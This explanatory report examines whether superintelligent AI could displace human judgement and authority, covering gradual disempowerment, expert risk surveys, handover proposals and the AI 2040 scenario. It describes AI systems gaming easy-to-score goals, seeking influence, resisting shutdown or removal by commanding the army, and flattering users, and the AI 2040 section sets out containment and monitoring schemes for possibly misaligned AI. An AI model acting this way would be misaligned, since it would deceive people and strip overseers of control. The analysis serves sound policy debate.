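# Whether a superintelligence could reorganise society and devalue human intelligence in governance and research

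## What it would mean for AI to displace human judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) displaces human judgement when it takes over work or decisions that used to depend on a person thinking something through. This is old and mostly uncontroversial, and few people want to go back to working out payrolls by hand. A larger change would come if AI systems could govern, do research and plan economies better than people can, because institutions would then have less and less reason to consult anyone. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether this will happen and how bad it would be if it did. They disagree partly about facts and partly about values, but a fair amount of the disagreement also comes from people using one word for several different things.

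### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that is unbeatable at chess but can do nothing else doesn't qualify, nor does a system that merely beats the average professional. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines machine superintelligence as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" that can also quickly bring about revolutionary economic and technological advances. It seems better to leave out this last condition, because whether such advances would follow is in dispute.

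This report uses "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense, which differs from the US administration's usage. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the term covers even a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

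As of December 2026, AI systems prove major theorems, write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of those laboratories' research. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, do much of this work. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI, describes the best systems of mid-2026 as performing at expert level across many professions. It also reports that the length of task an agent can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Use lags behind ability. According to US Census Bureau figures cited in the study, 42% of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January, but only 22% of all American businesses did. No released system yet does nearly all intellectual work far better than the best people, so superintelligence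 is still a prospect, though it is much easier to imagine than it once was.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. On this argument, researchers would be the first people replaced. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide audience in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom and colleagues later described what it would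 mean for work in general. They picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention, with economic growth plausibly rising by several orders of magnitude. They make an exception for work that customers want a person to do, such as making goods by hand. They assume this scenario, without arguing that it will happen, and ask what good policy would look like if it did.

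### Ability, authority and influence

Doing a task better, holding the authority to decide, and influencing what an institution serves are separate, and any of them can change without the others. So even if an AI system could do a public job better than the people who do it now, it would not necessarily get the job, and people would not necessarily lose control of what the job controls.

In the first year, the only change is that the AI drafts the budget instead of people. Finance officers tell it what the council wants, it produces the tables and text, the officers correct its mistakes, and the council argues and votes.

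A few years later, the drafts are better than anything the officers could write. The AI now also forecasts tax receipts, compares thousands of ways of dividing the money and recommends one, with reasons. The council still votes, so formally it still decides, but a councillor who wants to move money from roads to libraries has to argue against a forecast that nobody in the room can check. If the council passes the recommendation unamended year after year, much of the judgement has shifted to the AI.

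Then the city changes its charter so that the budget takes legal effect as soon as the AI issues it. This time authority has moved to the AI. Authority is the recognised right to make a binding decision, which is different from the ability to make it well. People often have one without the other. For example, a council of poor economists can pass a budget that the country's best professor of public finance has no right to pass. So evidence that an AI writes better budgets does not by itself justify letting it enact them. That also requires an argument that authority should go to whoever decides best, which many people reject even for human experts.

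Influence is harder to see than authority, because charters don't mention most of it. Residents shape what the budget is for by voting, but also because the city needs them. They pay the taxes and drive the buses, and if the city treats them badly enough they can strike or leave. If AI did most of the city's work and data centres provided most of its revenue, the people who run the city would have less reason to worry about whether residents are content. Residents would then have less influence, even though authority had not shifted and every councillor and resident still had a vote. The reverse could also happen. A city might let an AI enact the budget while residents keep firm control of its aims, if the AI follows their instructions faithfully and they can replace it when it does not.

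Human agency here means people's effective power to choose and change the course of their lives and institutions. A council with the legal authority to reject a budget written by an AI still has little agency if it has no staff left who could write another.

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend and value. If asked to cut waiting times at the city's clinics, an aligned system would try to get patients seen sooner rather than just change how the clinics count the wait. Alignment affects whether an AI's decisions would be good, but it leaves open who "the people it serves" are (the mayor, the majority, the residents too young to vote) and whether those people would rather decide for themselves, even if they decided slightly less well.

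There is some evidence that experts expect people's abilities to improve while their sense of agency weakens. Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) asked 301 experts to predict how twelve human traits and capabilities would change by 2035. Pluralities expected mostly positive change in decision-making and problem-solving, and in creativity. The experts expected mostly negative change in people's sense of agency and their confidence in their native abilities. Feeling in charge is different from being in charge, and a council could have either without the other. Still, the combination makes sense, because people with good AI advice may make better decisions but feel less like the ones deciding.

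### Market value and standing

Devaluation of human intelligence can also mean two things. Human thinking could lose market value, meaning that it earns less, or it could lose standing, meaning that it has less respect and influence.

If an AI drafts the city's budget, the city may need fewer analysts and pay the remaining ones less, which is a loss of market value. If a councillor objects to a spending line, is told that the system has already considered the point, and the meeting moves on, the councillor's thinking has lost standing, even if the salary is unchanged. Either loss can happen without the other. Courts pay jurors very little for their thinking, yet the jurors' verdict is binding. A highly paid actuary has no more formal say over the city's aims than any other voter.

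Displacement does not always bring devaluation, either. An analyst who no longer drafts anything but can spot the one bad assumption in the AI's forecast might earn more than before and be listened to more closely. Economists can track the market value of human judgement through wages. Its standing is harder to measure, but in the city's case one could at least count how often the council amends the AI's recommendations and how many of those amendments survive.

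### How experts rate the risks

Researchers on AI risk have names for both kinds of loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 risks, two of which are relevant here. An earlier team had distilled the list of risks from 74 existing frameworks. In this Delphi study, the experts answered the same questions in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

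"Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". Because the definition includes both the transfer of decisions and its effects on people, an expert could rate this risk highly out of worry about either.

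"Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers AI that destabilises systems reliant on human effort by creating economic or cultural value, including by reproducing human creativity and invention. Possible results include disruption of the creative and knowledge industries, a more uniform culture and "reduced appreciation for human skills". A single rating covers both the market value of human effort and its standing.

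For each risk, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or irreversible authoritarian rule. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

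Neither loss of agency nor devaluation was among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous AI capabilities, racing between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Even with pragmatic measures in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks. Loss of agency and devaluation were not among them, but no risk on the list fell below 5%. The panel's average for each of the two therefore lies between 5% and 10%, which is still high for a catastrophe within five years.

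The written comments explain the worry better than the averages do. One panellist put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, arguing that cheap controls seldom address a slow loss of human influence. Another expected the risk to be badly neglected over the next five years, when people might still be able to do the most about it. This panellist feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

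Three things would push the ratings for these two risks down. Five years is a short time for a process that most people who fear it expect to be gradual. The scale lists ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights and democratic norms, but a fall in the standing of human thinking has no obvious place in any of them. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the worst levels for security threats than for gradual social change.

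Other features of the study push its risk estimates up. One panellist, discussing the related risk of inequality and unemployment, noted that a million software engineers on $100,000 who each lost a year's work would reach the "catastrophic" threshold, even in a future where society flourishes overall. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than their colleagues. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency but just 51 in devaluation. Past forecasting research has found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than proven forecasters do. The study is decent evidence that people who work on these risks take both seriously, but weak evidence of the actual odds.

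Large companies write more about devaluation than about loss of agency. In their study of corporate disclosure, Saeri and colleagues found that 25 of the world's 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledged the risk of devaluation, and only four acknowledged the loss of human agency. Even in sectors that the Delphi panel had rated extremely vulnerable, 67% of the companies acknowledged devaluation and only 10% acknowledged loss of agency. Companies may not disclose every risk their managers understand, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public listing. Still, the gap is consistent with companies mainly reporting risks that affect their own finances. For example, a publisher can see in its accounts that AI has made manuscripts cheaper, but not that its editors have stopped disagreeing with the software.

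### Four views

Writers on this prospect hold roughly four views. Some think people will lose influence without anyone having chosen it, as the economy, the state and culture stop depending on them. Others think final authority over society should pass to AI once an AI makes better decisions than people do and they have good reason to trust it. A third group wants people to keep authority even where AI would decide better, and accepts that lives, money or time will sometimes be lost as a result. Sceptics expect no displacement on this scale, because they doubt that even great ability at intellectual tasks turns so readily into control of institutions.

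## The view that people lose influence because institutions stop needing them

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop depending on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They think that eventually nobody might be able to steer society, not even the rich or the people formally in charge. They also published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), as a position paper at a machine-learning conference. Position papers present arguments rather than experimental results.

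### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that large institutions mostly work in people's favour. There are exceptions, such as wars and pollution, but *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that humanity has so far grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these institutions.

Part of the explanation is that people control institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest is that institutions depend on people. Just as the city with the AI-written budget needed its residents, a national government needs soldiers and clerks, and a newspaper needs writers and readers. This dependence protects people even when nobody in charge cares about them. A king who let the peasants starve would soon have no harvest to tax and no army.

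AI could remove institutions' need for people. If a system can do a clerk's work for less money, the tax office will employ fewer clerks, and so fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that hold back from replacing people to be at a competitive disadvantage. A firm that insists on human decisions pays more and moves more slowly than its rivals, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

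80,000 Hours describes how AI adoption might proceed. A financial firm's AI trades better than human traders, and a politician with AI advisers wins an election. These early users gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The damage to everyone else comes last, after the systems have spent years pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. The board and the government keep their authority throughout this scenario, but it becomes hard to use without causing harm.

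### A state that no longer lives on wages

The incentives could change for a hypothetical government that raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages.

Better schools would cost this government an extra $5 billion a year and eventually raise wages by 10%. Revenue from wage taxes would also rise by 10%, or $8 billion, leaving the treasury with a net gain of $3 billion a year. That gain would be reason enough for a finance minister to pay for the schools, even one with no interest in children.

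Now suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes the owners of AI systems instead. It still raises $100 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages. The same schools, with the same effect on wages, now bring in $1 billion and lose the treasury $4 billion a year.

The financial case for health care weakens in the same way. When wages supplied 80% of the treasury's revenue, an illness that kept a twentieth of the workforce at home would have cost it $4 billion a year. When wages supply 10%, the same illness costs $500 million a year, and a minister who thought only about revenue would spend no more than that on preventing it.

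Rulers respect elections partly because of what they would lose by ignoring them. Suppose the president cancels an election and half the workforce goes on strike for six months. If taxes on workers fund 80% of a $100 billion annual budget, the government loses $20 billion, along with its train drivers, its tax inspectors and perhaps some of its police. If those taxes fund only 10%, the government loses $2.5 billion, and AI systems keep the trains running.

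If AI raised the government's total revenue tenfold, to $1 trillion, the 10% that came from workers' wages would be $100 billion, and the schools would pay for themselves more easily. But the strike would still cost only 2.5% of the budget. The return on educating workers depends on the amount of revenue their wages bring in, so it can rise without giving them more leverage, which depends on their share of the total. A rich, automated state could therefore have excellent schools even if it had little to fear from the people educated in them.

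This arithmetic includes no motive except money. Ministers may also care about the public or their reputations, and they can still be voted out while elections continue. The example shows that one incentive to govern decently gets weaker, but not whether the others would be enough without it. The closest historical comparison Kulveit and colleagues make is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' work.

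### How losses spread

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, collects common answers to the worry that people will lose influence. When the worry is about wages, the answer is often that the state can redistribute the profits. When it is that the state will stop responding to citizens, the answer may be that democratic values will constrain it, and when it is about those values, that better laws or a fairer economy will protect them. Kulveit thinks each answer is reasonable alone, but that together they keep shifting the burden to another institution that also needs people less and less.

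The institutions also act on one another directly. Companies that no longer depend on workers can still pay for lobbying and political campaigns. A government that no longer depends on wage taxes has less reason to resist the companies' influence. Its politicians may also be asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, so even a government that wanted to resist might need AI to work out how.

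Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Until now, ideas have spread only through living people. A religion that forbade farming would not have lasted long, because its followers would have starved or left. If AI systems grow the food and produce the songs, slogans and ideologies, an idea that harms people no longer destroys the economy that sustains it. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* (2026) compares such ideas to a virus that has adapted to one species and occasionally infects another. Nothing limits the harm it does to the second species, because its own survival never depended on that species.

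Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is one of the most detailed critiques of the argument, accepts that this old limit on culture would disappear. But he argues that people would still be the audience. They have strong instincts against dying, and if they also owned most of the wealth, they would decide which culture made money. So he thinks the cultural part of the argument is frightening only if people have already lost out economically. That seems right, and it makes the economic part more important than the equal treatment of the three areas suggests.

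### Christiano's version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning finds strategies by trying a great many and keeping those that score well, so it works best on goals that are easy to score. Getting Bob to vote for Alice is easy to score, unlike helping him work out whether she would build the kind of society he wants. Reported crime is also easy to score, but a police force can reduce it by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and a powerful enough system will find both methods.

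At first people notice these failures and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so the corrections also depend on trial and error. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers merely persuade them that their money is having an effect. Reformers sense that something is wrong but can't say what. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when most people agreed that things had gone badly wrong.

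In the second half of the post, some AI systems develop a drive to seek influence for its own sake. Training might not remove them, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Once such systems run the police, the bureaucracy and the army, a general might one day give an order that has no effect.

Christiano described what could happen if researchers failed to align AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if alignment largely succeeded, because companies and governments would need them less. This is a bolder claim, and most of their critics have disputed it.

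### Models, frameworks and some data

Several works from 2026 extend the argument, but few test it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a mathematical model. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting less visible, longer-term dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems competing for attention make this habit worse, and emergencies use up the money and analysts that governments need for long-range planning. With fewer people able to question the AI's recommendations, officials delegate more to it, and values written into it years earlier become hard to change.

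Sahoo turned this story into equations and simulated it. Human capacity to govern fell below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These numbers depend on the relationships Sahoo built into the model, so they aren't forecasts. A model in which neglected institutions recover after a scandal might never reach the threshold. The simulation does show that the story is coherent and that safeguards could delay the outcome without preventing it.

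*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* offers a framework, rather than a model, for how competition, standardisation and centralisation can each take influence away from people, with or without AI. Its author acknowledges that nobody has carefully tested it against past social transitions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this whole group of scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

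The data come from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of "situational disempowerment" in real-life chatbot use. This occurs when relying on a chatbot leaves someone with a distorted view of reality, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. Following a chatbot's advice is not enough to count, so accepting a correct answer about a tax form would not qualify.

The study's link to gradual disempowerment is a conjecture about teams. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those assisted teams work faster, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well than unassisted work would. Important work could then reflect less of what people care about, even though people still hold the jobs. The conversations can show whether individuals are letting chatbots judge for them, but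 not whether institutions are changing as a result.

### Whether aligned AIs would warn people

The most common objection is that a good enough AI would predict the problem. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post on the forum LessWrong argued that if AI systems are wise and faithfully serve their users, people will ask them where things are heading and change course if the answer is that everyone is about to lose power. This doesn't require everyone to cooperate. For example, a shareholder who learns that a new company structure would end shareholder control can vote against it.

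Some people go further and expect everyone to have a personal AI representative. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares using the right kind of AI to gaining prosthetic legs, as opposed to being carried by someone else. On this view, handing work to an AI makes a person more powerful, roughly as a good lawyer does.

Davidson applies the objection to the people at the top. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would want truthful advice, and they could get it if researchers had solved alignment. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to reach and keep. Davidson finds it hard to see how competition would push such people into giving up everything. People would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Davidson's rough guess is that everyone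 losing power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The best of several replies from Kulveit and colleagues concerns whom the AI would serve. In *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit doubts that the most capable systems will be personal representatives that people run in their garages. Powerful companies and governments will build them, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what those organisations want. For ordinary people to have the best AI working for them, they would first need to gain much of the power that corporations and states now hold.

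In the LessWrong debate, a co-author described a hypothetical government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than any person. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want national interests first, so the instructions become a confused mix of both. Factions then compete to edit them. The AI never disobeys anyone, but it ends up mostly promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, and everyone else is permanently left out. Another participant imagined asking an AI how to escape gradual disempowerment and being told that the government needs massive reform, that the AI can't legally help with that, and that it could offer some mental health advice instead.

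The co-author conceded that the paper had not directly answered the objection about warnings, and said that the answer depended mainly on how hard it is to coordinate. Good advice might be enough if competitors can easily agree to slow down, but if agreement is difficult, they could fall into the trap even though they know exactly what it is. Another defender argued that an organisation that takes days to consider its AI's advice would lose to one that lets its AI decide in seconds. The objector replied that people could avoid the delay by letting a loyal AI decide on their behalf, and still come out ahead.

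Another problem is that some people don't want the advice. One commenter imagined that half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a race to weaken AI oversight, but the other half think the idea is stupid, so the race continues. Even a perfectly loyal AI might not help if it respects its user's wish not to think about a problem.

These replies are good reasons to doubt that ordinary people would keep their influence, but much weaker reasons to think that the people at the top would lose theirs. Davidson accepts that ordinary people could lose influence without anyone plotting a coup, as owners and officials let markets take their course and everyone else gradually stops mattering. Most people, though, might find it hard to tell this apart from losing power to AI.

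Davidson also tried to write a more convincing version in which everyone loses. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but aren't fully truthful. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others come to believe it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own goals.

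This version is more plausible, but it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years. Davidson doubts that it would, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. The researcher Carl Shulman made much the same point in 2019, in the comments on Christiano's original post. He expected a half-aligned world not to last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the rest, and people who had lost the power to fix it would lose nearly everything. This is a serious problem for the claim that all of humanity could lose influence slowly, but less of a problem for the claim that most people could.

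### Whether voters could act early

If the danger comes slowly, voters could deal with it while they still have power. Davidson argues that a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops, unlike a coup, which people may notice too late. Only a few companies lead in AI, and governments already regulate companies. A legislature could require that a person be able to review, correct or stop important decisions. It could also tax income from AI and give every citizen a share before most people lost their jobs.

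Kulveit and colleagues support measures like these but regard regulation as a stopgap, because laws need governments that want to enforce them, and they argue that this willingness will weaken. They also suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. Rivalry between states makes the problem harder. Christiano expected that some countries might slow AI sharply, and that they would quickly fall behind in wealth and military strength.

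Timing also makes it hard to respond. In the early years people really would be getting richer, and a politician would have to justify restricting the cause. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that the slow phase might be short, with perhaps only a year between things going wrong and a military takeover by AI. That would leave little time to pass laws, let alone negotiate an international treaty.

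A guaranteed income might not solve the problem either. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people whose only income came from the state could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. Many would become something like full-time activists. They might eventually have to compete with digital beings that could live on the same resources in far greater numbers and seem more deserving. Supporting a "legacy human" would then look wasteful. The digital beings are speculative, but the pressure to lobby requires only a population that depends on a budget it does not fund.

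Still, early legislation seems to be the best answer to the argument within a single country. A right to income or a limit on automated policing is easier to win while the government still needs its citizens, and courts and habits can keep a rule in force long after the reason for it has gone. The answer is weaker where states compete directly, especially militarily, because one country's voters can't pass laws for another.

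### People who already do no paid work

Pensioners, young children and many people with severe disabilities do no paid work, yet rich countries spend a great deal on them. This would be hard to explain if institutions served only the people they needed, so votes, family ties and moral beliefs must also influence whom institutions serve.

The decent treatment of people who don't work is evidence that treatment doesn't depend only on usefulness. But it doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone were useful, because they live in societies that still need nearly everyone else. Children will grow up to pay taxes, and pensioners have sons and daughters who would object if the government let them go hungry. Workers also support pensions because they expect to draw one. A better test would be a country in which most citizens had no economic role and had kept their political power for generations.

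*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions the argument by asking how well institutions serve people now. Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions serve people at least tolerably, and that elections and other feedback still correct many mistakes. If this assumption is too generous, people have less influence to lose than the argument supposes. They would also find that influence harder to defend, because reforms have to pass through the same institutions.

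### Cheap substitutes or superintelligence

People could lose influence this way even without superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues say that no single leap in ability is necessary, and the mechanism only requires AI that is cheap and good enough. A system that keeps accounts slightly worse than a human bookkeeper but costs a hundredth as much could take most of the work. The government in the example would lose its wage taxes even if the AI that replaced workers was only adequate.

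The argument holds only if AI replaces people on a very wide scale. If AI replaced accountants, translators and programmers but not nurses, electricians and soldiers, the state would still depend on a large part of the population. A handful of people with irreplaceable skills would not be enough to preserve the wider population's influence, since they could bargain for themselves without helping the rest.

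Superintelligence could even strengthen the critics' case, because a brilliant adviser would be more likely to notice the danger and find a way out. The argument is therefore strongest for AI that can do most jobs but is poor at redesigning institutions, or that nobody trusts to redesign them. Some participants in the LessWrong debate expect roughly this kind of AI, since companies have strong reasons to build AI that does profitable work and weaker reasons to build AI that is wise about politics. Critics who picture a very capable and truthful assistant assume that AI will gain both abilities together, or at least become wise about politics in time.

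### Whether people could get their influence back

*Position* describes the possible loss as "effectively irreversible". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for such a loss. People must have lost their influence over society's direction and permanently lost any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not meet this standard by itself. People in cities, for example, depend completely on farmers they will never meet, but they can still vote to change farm policy.

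On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why delegation might become impossible to undo. If people hand the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers together are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to replace them. The first obstacle makes a reversal painful, but a determined society could retrain people and accept some poor years. Determination may not help if the AI systems would resist, but they would then be misaligned, and Kulveit and colleagues intended their argument to work without misalignment.

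Losing influence can also make further losses more likely. *Disempowerment spirals* gives the example of a city that slowly falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, and each success weakens the people who could have stopped the next one. Something similar could happen as AI took over government work. Each year, fewer officials would be able to run a department without AI, and there would be less money for anyone who wanted to try.

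The example also shows why a spiral need not be permanent. Cities have recovered from organised crime, often with help from a national government that the criminals did not control. A single country that had given up too much to AI might get similar help from abroad, or at least copy a more careful neighbour. If every major country gave up too much at about the same time, there would be nowhere to get that help. The case for irreversibility therefore depends heavily on how closely countries follow one another, and neither the original argument nor Sahoo's simulation establishes that they would follow closely enough.

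## The view that authority should pass to a trustworthy AI

Handover is a deliberate transfer of final authority over society to AI. Its supporters, called handoverists, want people to make this decision openly, and only once they have good reason to trust the AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear a different process, in which people lose influence without deciding to.

One prominent defence is Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the belief that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even if people suffer for it. Handoverists put human interests first and think aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests better than human officials do.

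The case starts from the premise that people tolerate the state because they need the services it provides, such as clean water, courts, pensions and protection from invasion. If another provider could supply these services better and more fairly, people should want that provider, even if it were a machine, just as they want the surgeon whose patients survive.

Handoverists can add that most people would give up very little. A voter in a country of 50 million has almost no chance of deciding an election, and has no say in most of what officials do afterwards. An aligned AI would also consider how much people like running their own affairs. If a town's residents wanted to debate and choose their own bus routes, even if they sometimes chose badly, an AI that reliably pursued what they value would let them.

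### Five arrangements

A handover of authority can be partial. Alexander describes five arrangements: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh places them on a scale that starts with today's human control. The first four names borrow from human institutions, which suggest who would have final authority in each arrangement and whether people could take it back.

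"Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long regarded itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular state, and it forced out several elected governments. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave nearly all political decisions to people and step in only when they threatened the constitution. It would make the final decision in such a crisis, and an election could not remove it.

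President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, would put an AI at the head of the executive. If the office kept the usual limits on a president, a legislature would still write the laws, and voters or legislators could dismiss the AI. People would then keep final authority, as long as the AI left when dismissed.

A parliament of angels would be an assembly of benevolent AI systems, so no system would decide alone. If citizens elected the members, they could vote them out at the next election, but they would have no regular way to get their authority back if the members chose their own successors.

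In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. An AI night watchman would have final authority over the use of force and would leave the rest of life alone. People might feel freer than they do under any present government, but they would have no force of their own to remove the AI if they wanted to.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander imagines building a godlike AI and, once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned, asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This "God" option leaves people with no final authority, and they could take it back only if the AI agreed.

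How much an AI does is separate from how hard it is to remove. President Claude would make far more daily decisions than the night watchman but would be much easier to dismiss. Someone might therefore prefer the watchman if they mainly fear bad decisions about schools, or the president if they mainly fear permanent mistakes.

### Lives lost to human decisions

The most urgent argument for handing authority to an AI is about safety. If an AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than human decision-makers do, then refusing to give it authority leads to avoidable deaths every year. The usual comparison is with self-driving cars.

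Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million kilometres, and a fleet of self-driving cars kills 40 people over 10 billion kilometres. Human drivers would have killed about 100 people over the same distance. Regulators don't need to understand the software to see that the cars are safer. A driver who insists on steering because it feels more dignified is putting pedestrians at risk. Nobody has a right to drive badly, and states already take licences away from people who do.

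This reasoning applies well to many public decisions. A health service could let an AI dispatch ambulances in half its districts and compare the number of deaths. If fewer people died in the AI's districts year after year, the service would need a very good reason to keep human dispatchers in the others.

The comparison with self-driving cars carries over less well to final authority. A self-driving car takes its passengers where they ask to go, whereas a government also has to choose the destination. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether to spend money on cancer care or nurseries. There would also be much less evidence. Ten billion kilometres of driving include many separate chances to crash, but if serious nuclear crises come once a decade, it would take a century to watch an AI handle ten of them. And a regulator can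 recall a faulty fleet without the cars being able to resist, whereas an AI that commands the army could prevent its own removal.

The safety argument depends on whether delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an AI government would prevent 5,000 deaths a year from causes such as medical errors and badly designed roads. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the AI is secretly misaligned and would kill 50 million people once in charge, and that ten more years of testing would halve that chance. Waiting ten years would lead to 50,000 preventable deaths, but cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save an expected 250,000 lives, so on these numbers people should wait.

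If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that human leaders start a war that kills 50 million people, and an AI government would prevent it, then each year of delay adds another 50,000 expected deaths. Waiting ten years would then lead to 550,000 expected deaths and prevent 250,000, so people should hand over authority at once.

The 5,000 ordinary deaths barely affect either answer. Both depend mainly on how likely people are to cause a catastrophe themselves, compared with how much the danger from AI would fall with more testing. People could also prevent most of the ordinary deaths without a handover, by letting an AI recommend policies and usually taking its advice. Keeping authority would then lead to extra deaths only when officials wrongly overruled the AI. Advice would do much less to stop a leader determined to start a war, which is the kind of danger the most detailed handover proposal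 mainly addresses.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its full title adds "Plan A" because the group means it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries don't trust each other, so they design an agreement that doesn't require trust. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the chips that already exist, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters estimate that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly trained AI on the remaining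 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Those hidden chips are one reason the plan doesn't put off superintelligence indefinitely. Another is that treaties break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI also needs less hardware to train, and eventually inspectors could no longer find it. The two countries therefore let AI advance up to a shared limit, which they raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the greatest human experts.

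During the pause, the plan allows that these systems may be misaligned and relies mainly on containing them. They run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and guards search people entering and leaving for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report suspicious behaviour to human monitors. Researchers also read the systems' written reasoning and deliberately build some misaligned systems to see how they behave. Billions of AIs work on alignment research. Alexander accepts that none of these safeguards would contain a superintelligence, which is why nobody in the scenario builds one yet.

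Ordinary life still changes enormously. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discussed the scenario's projection that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone receives a citizen's dividend, which Alexander values at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million a year in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. The economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to cap growth at 100% a year. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than enough of everything they need and to find the social changes bewildering.

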